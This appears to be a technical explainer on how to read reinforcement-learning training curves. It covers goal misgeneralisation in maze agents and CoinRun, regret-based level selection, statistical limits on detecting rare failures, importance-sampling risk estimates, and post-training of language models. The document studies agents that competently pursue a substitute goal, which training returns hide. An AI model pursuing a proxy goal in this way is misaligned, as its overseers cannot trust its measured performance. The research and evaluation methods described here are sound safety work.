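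$$\tilde V(p;\ell) = \max_q \tilde V(q;\ell) \quad\text{and}\quad V(p;\ell) < \max_q V(q;\ell) - C.$$

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are usually distinguishing, but a maze whose walls completely enclose the cheese is non-distinguishing, since no policy can reach it.

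Suppose two routes to the corner are equally short and the cheese lies on one of them. The level counts as distinguishing because at least one shortest route misses the cheese. But a mouse heading for the corner will still find the cheese if it happens to take the other route, so its success there does not show that it was looking for cheese.

Now suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the test levels are $C$-distinguishing, that the rest are non-distinguishing, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $p$ that is optimal for the substitute goal on the test levels and satisfies both

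$$J(p; D_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_q J(q; D_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$J(p; D_{\text{test}}) < \max_q J(q; D_{\text{test}}) - \beta C.$$

The proof uses the mixture formula and a policy chosen to always pursue the substitute goal and to lose more than $C$ in distinguishing levels by doing so. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, and it can lose at most 1 in them, so its overall training loss is at most $\alpha$ and therefore at most $\varepsilon$. In the test, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

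For example, if $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, a policy can be within 0.01 of the best possible training return and still be more than 0.9 below the best possible test return. Here $\varepsilon$ represents how imperfect training is, since in practice it never finds exactly the best policy.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether a learning algorithm finds it depends on which policies are easier to learn, and determining that requires experiments.

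### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran three experiments in 13-by-13 mazes, including the one with the cheese in the corner. They used PPO with domain randomisation, drawing new levels from a fixed mixture for every update. In all three experiments, the share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the test levels came only from the distinguishing generator.

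| World | Common levels | Rare levels | Substitute goal | Share needed for robust results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

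In the third environment, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Collecting keys eagerly is a good policy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

Rare levels could still number in the thousands. In the corner world, training lasted 200 million steps, and each update used 32,768 steps from 256 parallel copies of the game. If each copy received a new maze for every update, the agent saw about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of these came from the generator that places the cheese anywhere, and the agent still learned to go to the corner. At the smallest share, there were only about 16 such mazes.

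These shares depend on the world and the training settings, so there is no share that developers can treat as safe in general. In the dish world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once, to make the dish more prominent. When they included each position once, even standard training was fairly robust at small shares. In CoinRun, a share of only 2% was enough.

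Longer training helped a little. When rare levels made up 0.001 of the training mixture in the dish world, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish after the first 200 million steps. This is consistent with the theorem, since more training should reduce $\varepsilon$. Better results in the rare levels could have raised the training curve by at most 0.001, so the curve could have looked flat while the agents learned to pursue the intended goal.

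As the share fell further, longer training had less effect. After 1.5 billion steps, standard training was still less robust than most of the regret-based methods described below after 200 million.

### What the training curves would have shown

To check that the agents were not simply incompetent, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested them on common levels. The agents earned high returns on these levels in all three worlds, at every share of rare levels in training from 0 to 0.1. When that share is small, almost all the results in a training curve come from common levels, so the curve would have looked good even for the agents that later failed.

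The failure is even harder to notice because some mazes are unsolvable, so no agent can reach an average return of 1. The generators do not check whether the mouse can reach the cheese. In the corner world, about 18% of the common mazes are unsolvable, compared with about 7% of the rare ones, because walls can more easily cut off a corner. If we ignore the slight discount for slow solutions, the highest possible averages are about 0.82 and 0.93. The table compares two ideal agents, assuming that the second never comes across the cheese by accident in a rare maze.

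| Agent | Common mazes | Rare mazes | Training average, 1% rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds reachable cheese | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.821 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.82 | 0 | 0.812 |

With 256 mazes, the standard error is about 0.024, so the difference of 0.009 would be indistinguishable from noise. A researcher who didn't know the ceiling might also attribute the missing 18% to poor navigation and try to improve it.

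The unequal maximum scores also distort the generalisation gap. An agent that scores 0.82 on both common and rare mazes has no gap, even though it could have scored 0.11 higher on the rare ones.

### Why agents learn the substitute goal

A substitute goal is often easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may depend on simpler features, such as a fixed direction instead of the position of a coin, or provide more frequent feedback. In their version of keys and chests, for example, an agent has many more chances to pick up a key than to open a chest.

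*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a goal appeared temporarily during training. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the others. At first, the mouse moved up and left with equal probability. In the second stage, it reliably went to the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if possible. It went directly to the cheese only in the third stage.

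Elliott and colleagues plotted the agent's *regret*, the best possible return minus the actual return. Regret changed little within each stage of training but fell sharply between stages. During these drops, an estimate of the policy's complexity rose, which fits their theory that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

On a return curve, which is the regret curve upside down, the second stage would appear as a plateau. An experimenter who stopped training there would have an agent that goes to the corner, even though the cheese was usually somewhere else. The experimenter could not tell from the plateau alone whether the agent has the wrong goal or just navigates poorly.

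Earlier training can also affect which goal an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences in mazes. In each stage, the agent earned reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, and some agents had a second stage with a different object. In the basic experiments, the training mazes contained only the rewarded object, so the agent never had to choose. Brown and Young then had the agents choose between two objects, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects for 100 episodes each.

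The agents did not choose at random. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although the training reward did not require any.

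Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in one of their mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Which feature has more influence probably depends on the particular objects and how the network processes images, so assuming either result for a new agent would be risky.

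The agent often kept its preferences from the first stage through the second. If the two rewarded objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change its final preferences considerably. This doesn't show up in the second-stage return when the mazes contain only one object, because the agent earns the same reward whether it prefers that object or the first one.

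Brown and Young also present a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training stages. They report good accuracy, including for types of sequence they had not used to fit it. They have tested the model only in these small mazes.

### Choosing levels by regret

If rare levels have too little weight in training, an obvious remedy is to use them more often. This is easy when the experimenter knows which levels they are. When the experimenter doesn't, a program can look for levels where the agent has high regret. For policy $p$ in level $\ell$, the regret is

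$$G(p;\ell) = \max_q V(q;\ell) - V(p;\ell).$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret in common mazes, but high regret in most mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Suppose its regret is 0.02 in common mazes and 0.9 in rare ones, and the rare ones make up 1% of the mixture. If the program selects mazes in proportion to their regret, the share of rare mazes rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 31\%.$$

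This is far more than the 10% at which standard training became robust. As the mouse learns to find the cheese in these mazes, its regret falls and the program selects them less often.

Selecting the levels with the lowest return would not work, because many of them are impossible. A maze with unreachable cheese always gives a return of 0, but its regret is also 0 because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting by low return in the corner world, about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable in most of the training mixtures. The agents performed poorly even in common levels, probably because they rarely received any reward.

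Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for an ideal version of regret-based selection. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of those levels. Unlike the guarantee that a high training return gives, this one does not depend on how common each kind of level was in training.

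In practice, the program keeps a store of levels and updates it throughout training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods:

- *Robust prioritised level replay* samples new levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for the agent to train on.
- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall. If it finds one useful rare level, it can produce many similar ones.

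In the corner world, standard training failed when rare levels made up 1% of the mixture, but both methods were robust. When the program could calculate the exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every share of rare levels down to one in 100,000. Training took about twice as long because the program had to test extra levels to maintain its store.

### Where regret-based selection failed

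The exact regret is usually unknown because it requires the best possible return for each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate this by searching for the best route through each maze, but most environments don't allow such a calculation. They therefore also tested an estimate that uses only the agent's own results:

$$\hat G(p;\ell) = \text{highest return so far in } \ell - \text{latest average return in } \ell.$$

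This estimate is too low if the agent has never done well in the level. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent spends so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one chest. If it now averages one chest, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is about 2. In a common level, the same agent may once have opened three chests and now average 2.5, which gives an estimate of 0.5. The program then keeps the common level and discards the one that would have corrected the agent's behaviour.

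Something like this seems to have happened in the keys and chests world. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than standard training, and the program failed to increase the share of rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the biased estimates misled ACCEL even more than the simpler method because ACCEL has more freedom to change the levels.

Regret-based selection also fails if there are no distinguishing levels to find. When every training maze has its cheese in the corner, only replaying old mazes can't reveal that the mouse would ignore cheese elsewhere. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments because its changes never moved the cheese. In a separate experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese to a random position. It then prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the training mixture contained no rare mazes.

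That result is encouraging, but it depends on what the experimenters allowed the program to change. They had to make the position of the cheese adjustable, though they did not have to tell the program which mazes would reveal the problem. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, because giving those levels more weight could otherwise teach the agent the wrong behaviour.

Another limitation appears when no policy can have zero regret in every level, for example because the agent can't see some important feature. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out that the worst-case regret then has a lower bound above zero. Once the agent reaches that bound, the program selects only levels in which the agent can't improve further, and learning stagnates even if the agent could still improve in other levels.

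### Separate curves for each kind of level

An experimenter can find such failures by evaluating common and rare levels separately, whatever the training method. With 256 episodes in rare levels alone, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 0.03, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.10 is obvious.

An agent that gets a low return on the rare levels may have lost its competence, for instance because the images are unfamiliar, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. To tell these apart, the experimenter can score the same episodes again with a reward for the substitute goal. The agent never trains on this second reward. The table shows what three invented mice might score.

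| Mouse | Common mazes: finds cheese | Rare mazes: finds cheese | Rare mazes: reaches corner | Training average, 1% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for cheese | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.950 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.942 |
| Gets lost when the cheese moves | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.942 |

The second and third mice have identical training averages and identical returns on the rare mazes, but only the second reaches the corner. They also need different fixes, since more navigation practice might help the third mouse but would only make the second reach the corner faster. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal may also be more dangerous, because it can use its abilities to cause bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent mainly risks causing accidents.

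Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this comparison and found that the agents that did badly on the rare levels scored highly on the substitute goal. In the keys and chests world, where the substitute goal is harder to define, the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying. A mouse needs at most three keys in the rare levels, so carrying more suggests that it is collecting them for their own sake.

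Langosco and colleagues recorded two kinds of failure in CoinRun. They counted a failure of competence if the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralisation if it reached the end without getting the coin. They measured failures of competence on training levels and goal misgeneralisation on levels with randomly placed coins.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a more general test, which does not require a particular substitute goal. They calculated how probable a given path through a maze would be for an agent heading for some square, averaged over all possible squares, and compared this with the path's probability under simple rules that react only to what is directly ahead. For constructed paths that led to the cheese's old position, the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that the path was goal-directed. For paths that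 mostly wandered at random, it gave about 7%. The test worked in a small grid, but they say the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

The substitute goal can be hard to identify exactly. The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right, or to move to the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time kept moving right through it, which supports the first explanation.

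The agent's predictions of its return would have been misleading here. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, and researchers often log these estimates. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic could therefore predict a high return for an agent that had just missed the coin.

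A separate curve for rare levels is still an average, so it may hide differences among those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed. Some agents found the cheese in most positions but regularly missed it in others. To draw a separate curve for the positions that agents miss, an experimenter must first know that the cheese's position matters and test enough positions to find them.

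## How many runs and episodes are needed to find a rare failure?

Testing rare levels separately reveals a failure only if the agent fails on them often enough to be seen. Some agents fail once in a hundred thousand episodes, and an ordinary test will almost certainly miss this. A test that finds no failures still gives some reassurance, and we can calculate how much.

### A test without failures

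An agent's *failure probability* $p$ is the chance that it fails in an episode drawn from a stated distribution. If the episodes are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes therefore has a 37% chance of no failures in 100 episodes.

To see which values of $p$ a clean test makes implausible, we look for the value at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

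$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$. After 300 clean episodes, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 1%. This means that an agent with a higher $p$ would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, not that $p$ has a 95% chance of being below 1%. A bootstrap interval can't provide this limit, because resampling a set of successes never produces a failure.

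Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials and warn against calling a treatment harmless just because none of a few patients had side effects. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to reinforcement learning policies and calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. For 95% confidence, the number is 59. The formula can also set an upper limit on a success rate, and *REIN* (2026) uses it this way for language models. A model that gets a problem wrong in all of eight attempts could still have a 31% success rate on that problem.

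If the agent does fail during the test, the limit rises and the experimenter needs more episodes to support the same claim.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Episodes needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 470 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 770 |

These figures assume that the experimenter chose $n$ in advance. *CORE-RL* suggests adding episodes only while success still looks feasible, which saves computation but can weaken the guarantee. Suppose an agent fails in exactly 5% of episodes, and the experimenter wants 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Requiring 45 episodes without a failure would wrongly pass this agent 10% of the time. If the experimenter instead extends the test to 77 episodes after a single failure, and passes the agent if no more occur, that chance rises to about 15%.

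### Ten good runs

The same formula applies to whole runs. If an experimenter trains ten agents and all ten turn out well, the upper limit on the share of bad runs is still $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%.

Playing more episodes with the same ten agents doesn't lower this limit. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing an agent that fails in half its episodes, and otherwise produces one that never fails. Ten runs then have a 35% chance of producing no bad agents. In that case, even a million test episodes would all succeed, though an eleventh run could still produce a bad agent.

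We can also see this from the standard error. If the experimenter trains $R$ agents and tests each in $N$ episodes, the variance of the measured average failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}}}{R\,N},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance of the failure probability between agents and $\sigma^2_{\text{episodes}}$ is the average variance between the episodes of one agent. More episodes per agent shrink only the second term. In our example, the true average failure rate is 5%, and the two variances are 0.0225 and 0.025.

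| Test | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 100 episodes each | 1,000 | 4.8 percentage points |
| 10 agents, 10,000 episodes each | 100,000 | 4.7 percentage points |
| 100 agents, 10 episodes each | 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points |

A hundred times more episodes hardly improve the estimate, while spreading the original 1,000 episodes over more agents cuts the error by two thirds.

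A developer who will use only one agent needs many episodes with that agent, and the other runs matter little. But if the developer plans to retrain the agent every month, seeing no failures in the current agent is only weak evidence that later ones won't fail.

The choice of levels can add further uncertainty. In the motor-reversal benchmark of Benad and colleagues, each agent plays ten episodes in each of 20 levels. Even if all 200 episodes succeeded, the agent could still fail in up to 14% of the levels in that distribution, because the test sampled only 20 of them.

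### A clean test on different levels

Both limits apply only to the distribution that the experimenter sampled. Suppose the agent always fails on a rare kind of level that makes up one in 10,000 of those sampled. A test of 3,000 episodes has a 74% chance of containing no such level, and a test with no failures would give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If half the levels the agent encounters after training are of this kind, it will fail half the time.

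The limit does carry over if we know how much more common each level can become. If no level is more than $c$ times as frequent in the new distribution as in the old one, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of $c$. With $c = 50$, a limit of 0.1% becomes 5%. In the example above, $c$ is 5,000, so the clean test doesn't rule out any failure probability in the new distribution.

The agent's own settings can also differ between training and use. *BlinkMimic* (2026) describes a system that trains a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded movements. A few recordings still cause failures after the average return has reached its target. Failures logged during training are a poor guide to which recordings will make the final policy fail, because the training policy includes random noise, the simulator's conditions vary, and the final policy uses a running average of the network's weights.

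*BlinkMimic* therefore runs a separate test every 125 training iterations, starting from iteration 1,000. The test runs the averaged policy through the whole library of movements under the intended conditions of use and counts the failures in each second of each recording. *BlinkMimic* then starts 15% of training episodes at points chosen with a preference for seconds with more failures. It also gives weight to the ten seconds before each failure, since the humanoid may have begun to drift off course during that time.

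### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

If the acceptable failure probability is one in a million, the $3/n$ rule requires three million episodes without a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the founding study of this problem for reinforcement learning agents, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents on two simulated tasks. They looked for failures on the same distribution of starting conditions for which they wanted to know the risk.

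In one task, a humanoid starts in a randomly chosen standing pose and has to stay upright. It fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. In the other, an agent drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. Uesato and colleagues deliberately made the agents reliable. For example, they trained the driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which reduced the failure probability about twentyfold.

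Five agents were trained for each task. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An experimenter would need about 330,000 random test episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes.

Random testing was also a poor way to choose between checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid checkpoints from across training, excluding the early period when falls were common. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so an experimenter could only choose among them at random.

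To measure the failure rates, Uesato and colleagues then ran 160,000 episodes with each checkpoint, which took 231 processor-days in total. Although average return tends to rise during training, reliability didn't improve steadily, and the last checkpoint was not a safe choice. They suggest that falls were too rare during training for the algorithm to learn much from them. Some of the differences between the best checkpoints may be due to chance, though, since an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall only once or twice in this test.

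### Testing where failure is likely

They solve this by running more episodes from starting conditions in which the agent is likely to fail, then correcting for this oversampling.

1. During training, they record each starting condition $x$, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the policy used.
2. They train a second network, the *failure predictor*, on these records. It estimates the probability $f(x)$ that the agent will fail when it starts from $x$. Most of the failures in the records come from earlier and noisier versions of the agent, because the final one fails too rarely to learn from.
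3. To find a failure, they draw many starting conditions at random (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses), run the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat this until the agent fails.
4. To estimate the failure probability, they sample starting conditions from a distribution $Q$ that favours high predicted risk, and weight the results.

The weighting in the last step is called *importance sampling*. If $P$ is the original distribution and $C_t$ is 1 when the agent fails in test episode $t$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

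$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,C_t.$$

A failure counts for less if it came from a starting condition that $Q$ selects more often than $P$ does. On average, the estimate equals the true failure probability for any $Q$ that can select every condition in which the agent could fail.

Suppose 1% of poses are unsteady, and the humanoid falls in 1% of episodes that start from them and never otherwise. The true failure probability is 0.0001, so we expect 0.2 falls in 2,000 random episodes. If the experimenter starts half of the episodes from unsteady poses, we expect ten falls, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is then 10 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability.

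Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate has the smallest variance when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, assuming the predictor is accurate. So if one pose is four times as risky as another, the experimenter should select it twice as often, relative to how common it is. In practice, the program draws a pose from $P$ and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Discarding most of the poses wastes little computation, because running the predictor takes much less computation than simulating an episode.

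### How much the predictor saved

The first two rows of the table give the median number of episodes needed across the five agents. The other two give the number needed for a 95% chance that the estimated failure probability is within a factor of three of the true one.

| Purpose | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure | Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
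| Estimate the risk | Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the risk | Failure predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Estimating the risk takes far more episodes than finding a failure, even with the predictor. A search needs only one fall, so the predictor can miss other kinds of fall, but a reliable estimate must include all the important kinds in the right proportions.

The search for a humanoid's fall took 6 minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall speed-up was about 61-fold. The predictor also helped choose among the 50 checkpoints, and the one selected was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

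Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting conditions in which the agent had failed during training. This found a fall in about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid. But it found none for one of the five humanoids, since an agent can learn to handle the poses that once made it fall without becoming safe in similar ones.

### When the predictor looks in the wrong places

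The method relies on earlier checkpoints failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. They can fail much more often, as long as the same starting conditions are relatively dangerous for both. If the predictor overestimates every risk by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the weights and the estimate doesn't change.

The assumption would be false if, say, early humanoids fell from forward-leaning poses, while the final one fell only when its legs were crossed. The program would spend most of its episodes on harmless poses. A search could take longer than random testing, and an estimate of the risk would usually be too low.

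If the humanoid with 1% unsteady poses also falls in one out of 10,000 episodes that start from a steady pose, its true failure probability doubles to about 0.0002. Half of the 2,000 test episodes start from steady poses, so about 90% of such tests include no fall from a steady pose, and the typical estimate stays at 0.0001. Most of the other tests include one such fall, which has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and adds 1.98/2,000, or about 0.001, to the estimate. The average over many tests is correct, but a single test is likely to give either half the true risk or several times the true risk.

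A common precaution is a *defensive mixture*, in which the program draws a share $\lambda$ of its episodes from the original distribution $P$. This caps every weight at $1/\lambda$. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to put an upper limit on the probability that a system fails when it starts from a given set of states. The cap prevents one surprising failure from dominating the estimate, but the experimenter still has to run enough episodes to encounter that failure.

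Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided method, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. If the random test finds several failures, the experimenter uses its result. This protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common. But if the random test finds nothing, we can't tell whether the predictor has also missed failures.

The predictor can't reveal failures outside the sampled distribution either. An experimenter who knows the test distribution can substitute it for $P$ in the weights to get an estimate for the new conditions, but $Q$ must still cover every level in which the agent could fail.

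### Later methods

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use a similar predictor both for testing and for choosing training situations. Their simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, initially failed in 3.58 out of 10,000 episodes on uneven terrain, or about one in 2,800. They trained a second policy on terrain that the predictor rated as risky and switched to it whenever the predicted risk was high. After six rounds, the failure rate had fallen to 1.47 in 10,000. Part of this drop came from changing the switching threshold, without further training.

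They also tested a real robot arm that picks up a banana. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, but the weights made the 50 trials less informative than 50 ordinary ones. A standard measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2},$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of trial $t$. It equals the number of trials if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. Here it was 12.44. As a rough comparison, 12 ordinary trials without a single failure would still allow a failure rate of 22%. He and colleagues call these estimates imprecise and leave variation between training seeds untested, so the results say little about how a newly trained policy would perform.

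Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) also apply importance sampling to language models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, which studies models that answer school mathematics problems almost perfectly. Measuring a failure probability of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about 10 million random questions. The researchers generated around 100,000 versions of each problem by changing its names and numbers, and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In a problem about juggling balls, the model gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

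Kim and colleagues find such values with the *cross-entropy method*. The program starts with random questions, records which ones the model gets wrong, makes the values in those questions more likely in the next batch, and repeats this several times. It then estimates the failure rate with importance weights and a defensive mixture. In the best case, this required 156 times fewer answers than random testing for the same precision. Using this method, they also found that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on one problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

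Uesato and colleagues had rejected the cross-entropy method for their humanoid because the final agent fell too rarely to supply examples. Kim and colleagues ran into the same limit and left out combinations of model and problem that had too few observed failures. The method works for failures that random testing finds occasionally but too rarely to measure well.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no examples. They estimate how often a language model's random choice of words leads to a specified event when the question is fixed. To make the event more common, they alter a copy of the model's weights, guided by a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely. They then sample from the copy and correct the estimate with importance weights.

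A text's weight can become very large because it is the product of the weights of all its *tokens*, the words or word fragments that the model produces one at a time. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the copy does, the text's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how far the copy may depart from the original.

They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the work of altering the model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small, early language model, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is precise for so few samples, but not precise enough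 to tell which of two models is safer if one fails five times as often as the other.

### The average of the worst episodes

All these methods classify an episode as a failure or a success. If episodes can also be bad by degrees, a useful measure is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,X \mid X \le q_\alpha\,],$$

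where $X$ is the return and $q_\alpha$ is the value that it falls below with probability $\alpha$. Suppose an agent earns 0.95 in 18 out of 20 episodes, 0.5 in one and 0 in another. Its mean return is 0.88 and its median is 0.95. The worst 10% are the last two episodes, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.25. For an agent that earns 0.88 in every episode, the mean is the same but the CVaR is 0.88.

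How much a rare failure affects CVaR depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, one fall in 110,000 episodes is only about 0.02% of the worst 5% of episodes, so it barely changes CVaR. CVaR shows moderately rare poor results well, but very rare disasters still require a separate estimate of the failure probability.

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) apply CVaR over time within a run, between runs, and between episodes of one finished policy. At each of these three levels, they also measure dispersion with the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

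| Level | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time in one run | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations, in a sliding window | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of the drawdown |
| Between runs | Interquartile range between the smoothed curves | CVaR of the final performance |
| Between episodes of a fixed policy | Interquartile range of the returns | CVaR of the returns |

Chan and colleagues use changes in return over time instead of raw returns so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. The *drawdown* is the current performance minus the best so far. If the return falls from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, no single change is worse than −0.05, but the drawdown reaches −0.15. In the example with 20 episodes, the interquartile range is zero because more than three quarters of the returns are identical, so only the risk measure reflects the bad episodes.

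Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs per task and 30 episodes for each finished policy. During training, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, at about the same level, but SAC was more reliable on every measure. Both did relatively poorly on the reliability measures for finished policies. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had higher median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

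These comparisons average each algorithm's rank over the tasks, so they don't show how large the differences in reliability were. The Atari data also include only five runs per game, so the worst fifth is a single run.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies the same kinds of measure to agents that defend computer networks. According to the paper, measuring dispersion between runs is useful in practice because a developer needs fewer training runs to find one of the best agents when dispersion is low. The developer still has to look at a finished agent's worst episodes to judge how badly it might perform.

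## How should curves be read when the agent is a language model?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models that have already learned to predict text. Prompts and graders replace the mazes and cheese, which changes what the curves measure.

### Prompts as levels

A level is now a prompt, such as a mathematics problem or a request for a summary. The policy is the language model, each action adds one token to the response, and the episode usually ends when the response does. The reward typically arrives only once, at the end, so reward and return are the same number. It can come from two kinds of source:

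- A *checker* is a program that tests the response, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one. If it awards 1 or 0, the mean reward is the *pass rate*, the share of correct responses.
- A *reward model* is a second neural network that estimates how good the response is. It may have learned from human preferences, or it may be a general language model with grading instructions.

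Many methods also subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) includes this penalty in the quantity that training maximises. A curve may show the reward with or without the penalty subtracted. If the reward rises from 0.80 to 0.85 while the penalty grows from 0.02 to 0.10, a curve that subtracts the penalty falls from 0.78 to 0.75, even though the reward alone has risen.

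Besides mean reward, developers usually plot average response length, the entropy of the token choices, and accuracy on held-out benchmarks, which are sets of questions the model does not train on.

### Two reasons why a rising reward can mislead

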